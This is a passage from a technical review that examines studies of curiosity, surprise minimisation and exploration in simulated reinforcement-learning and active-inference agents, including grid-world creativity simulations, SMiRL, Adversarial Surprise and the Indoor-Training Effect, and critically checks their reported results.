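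The exception is an addition that makes the agent doubt whether it will move at all. The agent's own square gives a distinctive signal, so the information gain is again 0.305 nats, but the agent strongly dislikes that signal. If it prefers an empty square to the signal by more than about 28 to 1, the addition makes the move less attractive. Any change of direction might then have little to do with curiosity and instead be an attempt to avoid standing still.

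In other active inference models, the agent can use the information it gathers. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through an example in which an agent plans two moves in a T-shaped maze, with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. A cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which arm has the reward. The agent's most likely first move is to the cue, at 30 percent, compared with 27 percent for each arm. After the cue shows that the reward is on the right, the agent picks the right arm 52 percent of the time and the left arm 8 percent. The information term is zero by then because the agent has nothing left to learn.

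An agent on the 100 by 100 grid plans one move and remembers nothing, so what it learns about a move can't help it later. It is just as uncertain about "up" on the next trial, however many times "up" has worked. Because each square has exactly one outcome, the information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes. The score therefore reduces to entropy plus utility, the formula from Schwartenbeck and colleagues that gives an agent a permanent preference for variety.

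### The results

To measure creativity, Constant and colleagues adapted the scoring of the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people list unusual uses for a common object. Psychologists score the number of ideas, their range and how uncommon they are. The researchers treated each simulated agent's path as the creative product. A path was apt if it collected many rewards and reached the edge quickly, and novel if its movement entropy was high. They measured the creative process by the variance of the agent's free energy over the run, which they interpret as "effective surprise", a phrase from the psychologist Jerome Bruner.

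| Condition | Mean rewards | Mean trials to reach the edge | Movement entropy (% of maximum) | Variance of free energy | Total free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.98 | 50.01 | 0.05 | 0.0148 | −132.10 |
| Altered beliefs | 2.88 | 75.75 | 50.17 | 0.0101 | −133.73 |
| Moving rewards | 2.43 | 62.68 | 33.76 | 0.0219 | −131.61 |
| Both changes | 2.18 | 57.95 | 66.58 | 0.0180 | −132.33 |

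Movement entropy rose sharply in every perturbed condition. The agent's moves were about as varied as if it had split them equally among two directions when the rewards moved, three when its beliefs were altered, and a little over four when both changes were made. But the perturbed agents collected fewer rewards on average and took longer to reach the edge.

Results differed greatly between agents, which the averages don't show. A few agents in the perturbed conditions collected many more rewards than any baseline agent, and the best quarter of the agents with altered beliefs all beat the best quarter of the baseline group. But the median number of rewards fell in every perturbed condition. When both changes were made, even the quarter of agents with the least varied movement had higher movement entropy than the quarter with the most varied movement in any other condition.

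The free energy figures are hard to interpret because the reported totals are all around −132. Surprise can't be negative when outcomes are discrete, so neither can free energy, its upper bound. A reversed sign would explain the totals, and some active inference software does report the negative of free energy, including the model-fitting routine Smith, Friston and Whyte published in *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*. If the sign is reversed, the agents with altered beliefs had the highest total surprise of the four groups instead of the lowest.

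That would undercut a claim in the discussion, where Constant and colleagues write that agents with altered beliefs, with or without moving rewards, tended to improve their model of the world and so kept surprise down. The claim is hard to accept anyway, because agents that can't learn can't improve their model. The variance of free energy doesn't depend on the sign, and it was above the baseline for the agents with both changes.

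### A baseline with nowhere to go but up

Ninety-nine of the 100 baseline agents had a movement entropy of exactly zero, so each repeated a single move all the way. In the run the researchers illustrate, that move is diagonal, up and to the right. The averages fit 99 agents that took the same 50-move route and collected the same three rewards, plus one that took 51 moves and found one reward.

Comparisons with this group are weak. A straight path of 50 squares crosses 1.25 rewards on average, so the baseline of nearly 3 is partly due to a lucky map, and some of the drop in rewards under perturbation may only reflect that luck. The group's movement entropy of zero is also the lowest possible, so almost any disturbance would have raised it. An agent that walked straight but moved completely at random one time in ten would have a movement entropy of 22 percent of the maximum. The study has no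 group of randomly disturbed agents for comparison.

The zero probably arises because the baseline agents settle every tie the same way. When all eight neighbouring squares are empty, they score the same. The agents that van Oostrum and colleagues describe choose at random, with better moves more likely and equal moves equally likely. Surrounded by empty squares, such an agent would use all eight directions and reach about 95 percent of the maximum entropy without any perturbation.

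The agents also seem to have ignored rewards they could see. An agent on a 50-move diagonal walk sees about 200 squares beside its path, and the chance that none of them holds a reward is about 0.6 percent. An agent that liked rewards should have turned aside for them, which would have raised its entropy above zero. Nothing in the description of the agents explains this.

### A walker without curiosity

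Another problem is that altering the agents' beliefs may have perturbed the transition dynamics as well as the agents' model. In Smith and colleagues' simplified version of the simulation routine, the program uses one table to decide where the agent really goes and can use a second for what the agent believes. If the user supplies only the first, the program uses it for both. Constant and colleagues don't specify whether they supplied a separate table of beliefs. If they didn't, adding doubt about an action also made the action unreliable.

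This would greatly affect the entropy. If the additions accumulate and the real moves follow the altered tables, an action works 91 percent of the time after the first round and about half the time after the tenth, so roughly three in ten moves over the whole run don't go as intended. The agent's path would then vary even if it chose "up and right" on every trial.

A rough calculation can estimate how much such mishaps could contribute to the results. It uses a walker that does not seek information and always heads up and right. With altered beliefs, three in ten of its moves go to a random square in the window. With moving rewards, it steps towards a reward whenever it sees one next to it, which happens on 18 percent of moves. With both changes, it does both.

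| Condition | Movement entropy reported (% of maximum) | Movement entropy of the walker (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered beliefs | 50 | 52 |
| Moving rewards | 34 | 34 |
| Both changes | 67 | 66 |

The match shows that the rise in entropy isn't evidence of curiosity, since a walker with no curiosity produces the same numbers. It doesn't prove that the agents worked this way. The calculation assumes that they noticed rewards only when the rewards moved, which is strange, although the baseline results seem to require something like it.

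The reward counts suggest that agents gained little by turning towards moving rewards. If each reward stayed in place until the agent reached it, an agent that stepped onto every reward it saw would collect about 11 in 63 moves, but the average was 2.43. An agent that ignored rewards would land on about 1.6 in 63 moves, or 2.5 if the count ran for all 100 trials. Perhaps the program scattered the rewards again after the agent had chosen its move but before it arrived, so agents were moving towards rewards that were no longer there.

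The perturbed agents in the simulation still mostly kept to a heading and made detours from it. By contrast, an agent that chose among the eight directions at random would need around 2,000 moves on average to reach an edge.

### Completion times that don't agree

Constant and colleagues' statements about how quickly the agents with both changes reached the edge can't all be true as written.

| What the researchers report | What it implies for agents with both changes |
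|---|---|
| The mean completion time with both changes was 57.95 trials | They were the fastest of the three perturbed groups |
| This mean is high because the agents varied so much, and many finished in fewer than 50 trials | Many beat the baseline |
| Across all three perturbed conditions, only one agent finished in 50 trials, and it had moving rewards | None matched the baseline |
| Only agents with moving rewards, plus one with altered beliefs, finished in fewer than 63 trials | All took at least 63 trials, so the mean can't be below 63 |

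The geometry almost completely rules out the second statement, because the nearest edge is 49 or 50 squares from the centre and an agent can move at most one square at a time.

The mean of 57.95 also looks suspicious. The curiosity-free walker would take about 61 moves with moving rewards and 71 with altered beliefs, close to the reported 62.68 and 75.75. With both changes it would take about 87, which fits the last statement in the table but is far from 57.95. The mean may be low because the researchers recorded a zero for agents that never reached the edge. Those zeros would also look like very fast finishes in a chart, but the researchers don't explain how they scored unfinished runs.

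The conflict affects one of the main conclusions, that there seemed to be a trade-off between novelty and aptness. By mean completion time, the perturbed group with the highest movement entropy was also the quickest, which contradicts that conclusion. If no agent in that group finished in fewer than 63 trials, the trade-off could be real.

### Agent 47

The best evidence for the exploration bubble is Agent 47, from the condition with moving rewards. It reached the edge in 50 trials and collected 3 rewards, as nearly all the baseline agents did. The variance of its free energy, 0.0148, also matched the baseline mean. But its movement entropy was 19.57 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.05 percent for the baseline. Constant and colleagues present it as having done the task as well as the baseline group in a much more original way.

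The difference is smaller than it sounds. An agent that used only two directions would reach that entropy by taking the less common one on about 15 percent of its moves. Since agent 47 took about as few moves as possible, nearly every move must have brought it one square closer to the edge it reached. It may have gone up and right most of the time and occasionally just up. Its moves were less varied than the average in its own condition and than those of the straight walker that takes one random move in ten. The researchers also picked it afterwards from 300 perturbed agents, so it may have been lucky.

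### Can a product of chance be creative?

Constant and colleagues acknowledge many of the simulation's limits. They report that no condition did best on aptness, novelty and surprise together, and that many perturbed agents moved in more novel ways but performed poorly, so they were not creative by the study's own definition. They treat free energy as a marker of creativity, not its cause. They also describe important gaps between the simulation and human creativity, and suggest that the problem may matter more for robotics than for psychology. They note that it is still debated whether people are predictive processing agents at all.

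Leder and Pelowski (2024) give a related warning in *Metaphors or mechanism?*, published in the same journal issue. They say that metaphors in the psychology of art have helped researchers think but have tended to be hard to translate into concrete mechanisms, and they see the same challenge for predictive processing. The simulation does translate the metaphor of a bubble into code, but the code can produce varied movement in several ways, and the measurements can't distinguish exploration from the others.

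The researchers also anticipate the objection that random outcomes aren't creative. They reply that a creative product is defined as new and apt, regardless of how it came about. They point to Jean Arp, Max Ernst and Marcel Duchamp, who let chance shape their materials, and argue that calling the results uncreative would clash with common intuitions about modern art. A critic could say that the creativity lies in the artist's decision to use chance. Constant and colleagues doubt that creativity requires such a decision, because artists themselves have challenged the idea of the lone genius, and they suggest that it may depend on the observer's judgment.

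This is a reasonable defence of calling an accidental path creative, but a path can be creative in this sense without the agent having explored anything. An artist who lets paint drip can look at the result, keep it or paint over it, and reuse a lucky effect on the next canvas. The simulated agents could do none of this with learning switched off. Agent 47 could not recognise that its path was good, and it would have started a second run with the same beliefs.

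## Simulations that vary how unstable the world is

In the four-condition grid study, the rewards either never moved or moved on every trial, and the agents carried nothing over from one step to the next. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tested several rates of change in between, using agents that develop preferences over time through a mechanism called Pepper.

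A Pepper agent first learns a model of a 16 by 16 grid of frozen tiles, holes and goals. The researchers then stop training the model and run the agent for 50 episodes of 50 steps each, with no reward for reaching a goal. The model sorts what the agent encounters into categories, and at first the agent likes them all equally. After each episode, the agent adds to its count for every category it met, and in the next episode it prefers the categories with higher counts. It plans using expected free energy, so it weighs these preferences against the search for information.

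In one version the map never changed. In the others it changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, so a 50-step episode contained one, two, four or about fifty changes. Sajid and colleagues label these versions 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent volatility, although the rates of change are not evenly spaced.

The measure of exploration was the Hausdorff distance between an agent's paths in different episodes. To compute it, take each square on one path, find the distance to the nearest square on the other path, and keep the largest of these distances. Two paths that run side by side three squares apart have a distance of 3. Because only the largest distance counts, a single detour that strays ten squares gives a distance of 10, even if the paths are otherwise identical.

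In the static world, agents kept to a small patch of the grid. The distance between paths was greatest when the map changed every 20 steps, and those agents took long routes away from their starting squares. When the map changed at every step, the distance fell. These agents had settled on two favourite spots and headed straight for the nearer one, however the map changed.

The rise is harder to interpret than the fall. Agents in the static world always started from the same square, while agents in the volatile worlds started from a different one each time. Two agents that stand still eight squares apart have a Hausdorff distance of 8, so the different starting squares could account for some of the rise. They can't explain the fall, because the starting squares varied at every volatile level.

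The fall did not clearly appear in agents that learned preferences over the rewards attached to tiles, in agents with no learned preferences, or in agents whose preferences lasted only five episodes. The agents with no learned preferences relied on information alone, so their results count against the explanation that information went out of date too quickly. The fall seems to require a long-lasting preference for familiar states. Sajid and colleagues suggest that the agents were disregarding the changing map as noise. The model had also trained on maps that changed every five steps, so a change at every step was faster than anything in its training.

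In a second experiment, Sajid and colleagues put three agents in a small 3D room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, and rearranged the tiles every ten steps. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attribute this to preferences that built up quickly, a small number of possible scenes, and a model that predicted them well. The walls were also the only part of the room that never changed, so the unstable floor seems to have led to a version of the dark-room problem, in which an agent avoids surprise by staying where little changes.

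### Rewarding what is familiar

Pepper agents mix a liking for the familiar with a search for information. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) made familiarity the whole reward in *SMiRL*, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. The procedure is simple:

1. At the start of an episode, empty the record of visited states.
2. Let the agent act and observe the new state.
3. Reward it with the logarithm of the probability that a statistical model, fitted to the states visited so far, gave to the new one.
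4. Add the new state to the record and refit the model.
5. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to earn more of this reward, and start again.

Suppose one cell of a Tetris board has been full in a tenth of the positions so far. In the next position, it contributes −0.15 bits to the reward if it is empty and −3.3 bits if it is full. The policy also receives the fitted model's parameters, because the same board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another. This lets the agent accept some surprise now to make later states more predictable.

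These agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without ever receiving the game's reward, and did as well at staying alive as an agent trained to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff braced itself against the ground at the edge. Another stayed on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw objects at it, and a third jumped forward to stay on a treadmill. Agents that sought novelty did badly in the same worlds. They built ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris, and the humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

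The skill an agent learns depends on where an episode begins. A Tetris board starts empty, so the agent clears rows to keep the board close to its familiar state. When Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent stacked its blocks towards that pattern. An agent that began each episode in a disordered state might well learn to preserve the disorder.

Agents that only minimised surprise also struggled to find distant refuges. In a haunted-house maze, enemies chased the agent, and the only safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. The agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a bonus for rarely visited states. It then learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early in the episode but much less later. The treadmill humanoid also learned to walk better with a novelty bonus.

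### A test for instability

Berseth and colleagues call a world unstable if disruptive events keep producing new states even when the agent does nothing purposeful. To test for this, they measure the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one that seeks novelty, one that minimises surprise, and one that acts at random. The novelty seeker uses random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations that a network predicts badly. The researchers subtract the random agent's entropy from that of each of the other two agents and add the differences. A negative total indicates an unstable world.

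| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Novelty seekers become skilled in stable worlds and surprise minimisers in unstable ones, because each develops skills only where its goal is hard to reach. In Tetris, which is unstable, random play produces nearly as much variety as deliberate novelty seeking, so a novelty seeker gains little by learning, but a surprise minimiser has to become good at the game. In Berzerk, which is stable, random play stays close to the most predictable states, so a surprise minimiser has almost nothing to learn, while a novelty seeker must act with skill to see more.

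The test assumes that both trained agents learned their objectives. In River Raid, the surprise minimiser ended up with more entropy than random play and the novelty seeker with less. The total is near zero because these two failures cancel out, so it isn't evidence about the game itself.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes one way to stop a novelty seeker from chasing noise, which is to reward it for learning progress. Learning progress is how much better the agent's model predicts an observation after learning from it than before. Television static stays just as hard to predict, so in principle the agent stops getting rewarded for watching it.

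### One policy disturbs, the other calms

A surprise minimiser has nothing to do in a stable world, so Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) gave it an opponent. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, two policies take turns moving the same body. Control receives the familiarity reward from SMiRL. Explore receives the negative of Control's reward on its next turn, so it tries to leave the body where Control will find it hard to reduce surprise. Only the second half of Control's turn counts, which gives Control time to pass through surprising states on the way to an unsurprising one. Explore disturbs Control by choosing its starting state, without changing the rules of the world.

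The researchers followed this contest in a small grid world with a dark room and a room full of random changes, joined by a door whose position varied. Each episode began in the noisy room with the door open. Control had 32 steps, then Explore had 32, then Control had 32 more. The behaviours appeared in this order:

1. The agent wandered at random.
2. Control learned to find the door and go to the dark room.
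3. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and go as far from the door as possible, so that Control couldn't get back in time.
4. Control learned to use its first turn to enter the dark room and lock the door.

Locking the door is useful only because Explore will soon try to leave. An agent trained on familiarity alone could learn to go to the dark room, but it would have no incentive to lock itself in.

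In a larger grid with four rooms, the two-policy agent visited every room during training, and more rooms per episode than the rival methods. The SMiRL agent stayed in dark rooms or turned to face a wall, much as the Pepper agents had. The novelty seeker got stuck on the flashing lights. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations, and can divide its time freely among rooms, spends time in each in proportion to $2^h$, where $h$ is the randomness of what it sees there, in bits. With three dark rooms and one containing five lights that switch on and off at random, it would spend 32/35 of its time, or 91 percent, with the lights.

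A proof also shows that the contest makes the agent explore, provided that the agent can always reach some dark room in exactly one turn. Under this condition, the agent will get within one turn's travel of every state. This guarantee is loose when turns last 32 steps on a small grid, and the agent did better in the experiments.

Agents trained this way also scored higher than the others on three of four Atari games, without being trained on the score. SMiRL scored highest on the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise mostly means not being hit by cars. The comparison used the best three of six runs for each method, so these results reflect the methods' better runs rather than their typical performance.

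### Agents that choose between seeking and avoiding surprise

An agent could also learn which goal suits its world. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses whether to reward the agent for surprise or for familiarity. At the end, it scores that choice by how much the entropy of the visited states differs from a random agent's, as a fraction of the random agent's entropy. If the random agent gets 10 bits, an agent that gets 13 scores 0.3 and one that gets 6 scores 0.4. A large difference is meant to show that the agent has control over its world.

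The algorithm chose to seek surprise in a static maze, where the agent found the exit, and familiarity in Tetris, where it survived. The most informative test used a field of randomly moving butterflies that disappear when the agent catches them, because the researchers could change the number of butterflies and keep everything else the same. With very few butterflies, a random agent rarely caught any, so catching them made the biggest difference to the entropy. The algorithm settled on familiarity, and the agent caught nearly all of them. With many butterflies, even random movement caught plenty, so the algorithm settled on surprise and the agent learned to dodge them. At densities in between, the algorithm switched between the two.

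So the same design produced opposite behaviour when only the crowding changed. Dodging butterflies was new behaviour too, but it earned a low score. The algorithm picks whatever behaviour gives the agent the most influence over entropy, which isn't necessarily useful.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object that switching goals keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, they propose a single reward, called PRIME:

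value of an action = expected information gain − λ × noise that no learning can remove

While there is something to learn, the information term is large and the agent explores. Once it has learned how a region works, only the penalty remains, and the agent prefers calmer actions. The experiments used the same settings for the small maze and the small butterfly field.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best share of maze episodes reaching the exit |
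|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement (seeks states where its models disagree) | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND (seeks novelty) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds, but so did RND, an ordinary novelty seeker that should have failed with the butterflies. PRIME's success there seems to come more from seeking novelty than from minimising surprise. It estimates information gain by counting how often it has tried an action in a given situation, and its description of the situation includes the number of butterflies left. Each catch therefore leads to a less familiar situation and a larger reward. Whether novelty seekers suit stable worlds and surprise minimisers suit unstable ones depends a good deal on how a designer describes the states.

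In the maze, every agent without a task reward stopped going to the exit late in training, and PRIME's exit rate fell to 0.04. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because an agent that has fully learned the maze has nothing more to gain from it.

The clearest case of instability getting an agent to move comes from agents that seek empowerment, meaning control over what happens next. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) trained agents to seek novelty, information gain or empowerment in grids that were either deterministic or had walls or balls that moved at random. The agents used Dreamer, a system that learns its own model of the world from images. In deterministic grids, the empowerment seeker stayed in a "comfort zone" with plenty of open space. In the random grids, staying put no longer preserved its control, and it roamed continuously.

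When the walls were harmless but moved at random, the information seeker saw a great variety of scenes but hardly ever reached a goal. Its reward depends on how much the model's description of a scene changes after the agent sees it, so randomly moving walls keep the reward high even when the agent has nothing more to learn. This agent would still score highly on a measure of exploration such as the entropy of observations.

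A simpler agent in the same study, which counted outcomes in a table, had a related problem on a grid with ice and lava. When rewarded only for seeking information, it discovered the most states but often slid into the lava while trying to predict the ice. When rewarded only for empowerment, it never died because it never left its starting square. With both rewards, it explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice.

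### When the agent can't keep up

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model with three billion parameters to choose actions, rewarding it only for task success, not for exploring. They varied how long each world lasted before a new one replaced it, with averages of 30, 10, 3 or 1 episodes. The scores below set random play at 0 and an agent that already knows the answer at 1.

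| Average life of a world | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that learned exploration disappears when worlds don't last. That is plausible, but their scores alone don't establish it. When a world lasts only one episode, what an agent learns there can't help in the next, so even an ideal explorer would score lower. The scores also can't show a peak like Pepper's, because Rentschler and Roberts didn't include a world that never changes.

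Exploration can also rise after a single change. *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (2025) reports a navigation task in which the environment changed halfway through training. With the proposed method, a measure of exploratory behaviour rose quickly in the new environment and fell in the old one, so the agent wasn't just becoming more erratic everywhere. However, the averages cover only successful runs, so they exclude agents that explored and still failed.

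To respond to volatility, an agent has to recognise it and let it affect how it chooses. Piray simulated agents that couldn't recognise volatility. They mistook real changes for noise and explored too little when their world was changing fastest. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), the baseline agent infers whether its surroundings are volatile or stable, but its design doesn't let that inference affect how it chooses. A second version chooses more randomly when it is unsure which option is better, whether or not the world is changing.

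### What a toy world can settle

A toy world is good for testing general rules because a researcher can change one thing, know exactly what changed, and run it again. The rule that more volatility means more exploration fails these tests. The specific numbers probably don't apply elsewhere. Pepper's peak at one change every 20 steps was found in agents with 50-step episodes and a particular model, and there is no reason to expect a robot or a rat to peak there. Comparisons between games are even weaker evidence, since Tetris and Berzerk differ in far more than their stability. The butterfly field is better evidence because only the number of butterflies changed.

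The results support a limited form of the claim that unstable surroundings can draw out new behaviour. Instability can remove the easy way to satisfy a goal. The empowerment seeker could no longer keep control by standing still, and Control could no longer stay calm by simply walking into the dark room. Their next behaviour depended on their goal. Surprise minimisers usually tried to get rid of the instability, as Control did with its most sophisticated skill, locking itself in.

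Most of these agents also learned their behaviour over many episodes in the unstable world, whereas an exploration bubble is supposed to get something new from an agent whose model doesn't change. Pepper comes closest, because its model was frozen and only its preferences changed. But its agents had no task, so we can't tell from their wider paths whether they found anything useful. Mantiuk and colleagues tested usefulness by moving their trained agents to new layouts with real rewards. In the random worlds, the agents that had sought empowerment did better on this test than those that had sought novelty or information. But the new layouts were as random as the old ones, so the test doesn't show whether practice in an unstable world helps an agent in a stable one.

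## Experiments that alter the transition dynamics

An agent can do better in a noisy environment if it trains in a less noisy one. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found this in simple versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The name comes from the idea that tennis players may learn their strokes better on an indoor court even if they will compete in the wind.

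The experiment compared two kinds of agent, both tested in a noisy version of a game. One kind had trained in that version, and the other had trained in the ordinary game.

Bono and colleagues built 33 variants of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They varied the layout, the amount of noise, and how the ghosts or the opposing paddle moved. Some ghosts wandered at random, some tended to follow PacMan, and some could teleport. By the counts in the paper, 36 of the 60 variants had added noise.

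The agents used either Q-learning or SARSA, two simple learning methods that keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, the agent shifts the estimate for that move 5 percent of the way towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the estimated value of an action in the new state. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes there.

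The researchers tested each method with two exploration rules, ε-greedy and Boltzmann. An ε-greedy agent makes a random move with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. A Boltzmann agent sometimes picks each action, but favors those with higher estimates. The researchers averaged each result over 500 agents that trained for 1,000 games each, with ten test games after every ten training games.

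### How the noise works

The researchers computed the full transition table of each game and added a random number to every entry. If a transition had probability $p$ in the ordinary game, its new probability is

$$\frac{|S|\,p + \delta}{|S| + \sum \delta}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\delta$ is the random number for that transition, and the sum covers all the states the agent might land in. The random numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise setting or 0.5 in the high-noise setting. The program draws new ones before each game.

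In a game with 1,000 states, a transition that used to be impossible, such as PacMan jumping across the board, has $p = 0$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the random numbers sum to zero, its new probability is 0.1/1,000, or one in 10,000. That is tiny, but nearly a thousand other impossible transitions have also received a random number.

About half of those numbers are negative. A draw of −0.1 would give a probability of −0.0001, which is meaningless, so the program must do something else with it. Bono and colleagues don't explain what, and neither does Bono (2022), in *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the master's thesis in which the work began. The choice makes a real difference to how often the game makes a jump that the ordinary rules forbid:

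| Treatment of negative draws | Forbidden jumps, low noise | Forbidden jumps, high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Replace them with zero | 4% of moves | 17% of moves |
| Drop the minus sign | 7% of moves | 29% of moves |

These shares are nearly the same for any large number of states, because the formula multiplies the original probabilities by $|S|$. Without that factor, an ordinary move in a game with 1,000 states would have only about a 2 percent chance of working, even with low noise, if negative draws were replaced by zero.

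### The calm-trained agents often won

In PacMan, which had the largest set of comparisons, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy tests than agents trained with it. On one layout, this held for both learning methods, both exploration rules and both noise levels. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. In the supplement, Bono and colleagues report similar results for deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network. They averaged these results over 50 agents, each trained for 10,000 games.

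The effect also appeared when the change had a recognisable meaning. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. A similar comparison in Pong showed a smaller advantage, although the paper's text and graph caption differ on which paddle was used for training and which for testing.

The effect was common but not universal. The body of the paper describes "several cases" and includes a PacMan layout on which the noise-trained agents did better, although the abstract could suggest that the effect appeared in all 60 variants. The researchers show the size of the gaps in graphs and otherwise rely on significance tests. With 500 agents on each side, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so these tests are a poor guide to size.

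An odd result in the thesis may point to a fault in the program. Bono reduced the standard deviation of the noise to $10^{-11}$ and still saw the agents perform much worse than in the ordinary game. Noise that small should cause a forbidden jump about once in 250 billion moves, so the agents should never have met one. Some other difference between the noisy and ordinary versions of the program may have caused the drop, at least in 2022. The supplement to the later paper includes a zero-noise setting, but Bono and colleagues present it as a bound on performance, not as a check for this problem.

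### Why calm training might win

Bono and colleagues propose an explanation based on what the agents explored. They calculated the percentage of all state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. On a PacMan layout where agents trained in the calm environment did better, both kinds had tried nearly all the same pairs. On the layout where agents trained with noise did better, a large share of the pairs had been tried by only one kind.

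The correlation between this percentage and the noise-trained agents' advantage was 0.43 across the PacMan variants and 0.26 in Pong. (The 2025 paper defines the advantage the other way round, which would reverse the finding, but this is probably a slip because the definition in an earlier version fits the argument.) The proposal is that noisy training helps only when it leads an agent to situations it would otherwise miss.

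That is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it. The variants differ in size, walls and ghosts, and any of these could affect both what the agents explore and which agent wins. Playing well could also lead to more exploration, since an agent that survives longer has time to try more pairs. A better test would be to let the calm-trained agents practise the pairs they had missed and see whether they caught up.

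Overlap also does not explain the main result. We would expect agents that have tried the same pairs to perform equally well, so something else must give the calm-trained agents their lead. In the thesis, Bono suggests that noise may leave the game with too little structure for an agent to learn from.

The way these agents learn illustrates this suggestion. Suppose an agent estimates that a good move is worth 0, and a random jump then lands PacMan on a ghost, losing 200 points. The estimate falls by 5 percent of 200, or 10 points, half the value of a food pellet. Although the move is no worse than before, the agent needs about 14 ordinary updates to undo half of that drop. In the calm game, no random jumps distort the agent's estimates this way.

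Agents also have little to learn from the noise. Because the program redraws it before every game, an agent can't learn where a particular jump leads. On average the jumps are equally likely whatever the agent does, so they add about the same amount to the value of every action. The best policy for the noisy game should therefore be close to the best policy for the calm one, except that the agent should care slightly less about the distant future. If so, an agent trained in the calm game learns nearly the same policy with fewer distractions. With unlimited training and suitably shrinking updates, the noise-trained agents should at least match the calm-trained ones, so the Indoor-Training Effect is probably about how quickly agents learn.

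This result counts against the simplest version of the exploration bubble. Random jumps give an agent very varied experience, but in many of these games the agent would have done better without that experience.

### Exploring a calm world before the wind blows

Other experiments show that broad experience helps when the world changes. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to reach a goal on a windless seven-by-seven grid. They then tested the agents, without further learning, in a wind that blew the agent two squares down with a probability of 40 percent.

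One agent used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. Another used a directed rule called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s, a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s, a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s, a)$ is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, an action the agent has tried once gets ten times the bonus of one it has tried 100 times. The bonus draws the agent to neglected corners of the grid even after it has found a good route to the goal.

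Over 100 runs, the UCB agents coped with the wind better than the ε-greedy agents. Random exploration gives an agent little practice with the kind of displacement the wind causes. An agent that makes one random move in ten, with four directions to choose from, will make two random downward moves in a row about once in 1,600 tries, while the wind has the same effect two times in five.

A companion experiment changed the agents' starting position without using wind. On a five by five grid, the agents always trained from one corner and started the test from another. All of them learned the training task, but the ε-greedy agents did worst in the test and varied most between runs, while the UCB agents reliably found the best route. The ε-greedy agents did best when nine in ten of their moves were random, but they were still far behind. The researchers picked each method's best setting by its test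 scores, which gave all the methods some help.

Two methods with fairly simple exploration also beat ε-greedy Q-learning on the five by five grid, so exploration wasn't the only thing that mattered. Jiang and colleagues think these methods did better because they update their estimates along a whole route at once, so the agent learns about every square it passed through from a single success.

These results conflict less with the Indoor-Training Effect than they seem to. The successful agents on the windy grid also trained in a calm world. They benefited from searching that world deliberately and didn't need noise to move them around it.

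Jiang and colleagues then tested the idea on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. Their method, EDE, trains several value estimators together and directs the agent to where their estimates disagree in ways that more data could resolve. Agents that also sought out unpredictability that more data could not remove did worse than a standard DQN agent, for much the same reason that novelty bonuses fail when an agent encounters flashing lights.

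EDE's median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of the method it built on, which estimates values in a similar way but has a less sophisticated exploration strategy. Results vary greatly between games, as these scores on unseen levels show. PPO is a widely used method that improves the policy directly, and prioritized level replay is a method for choosing which levels to practise.

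| Game | PPO | Prioritized level replay | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 1.8 | 13.3 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
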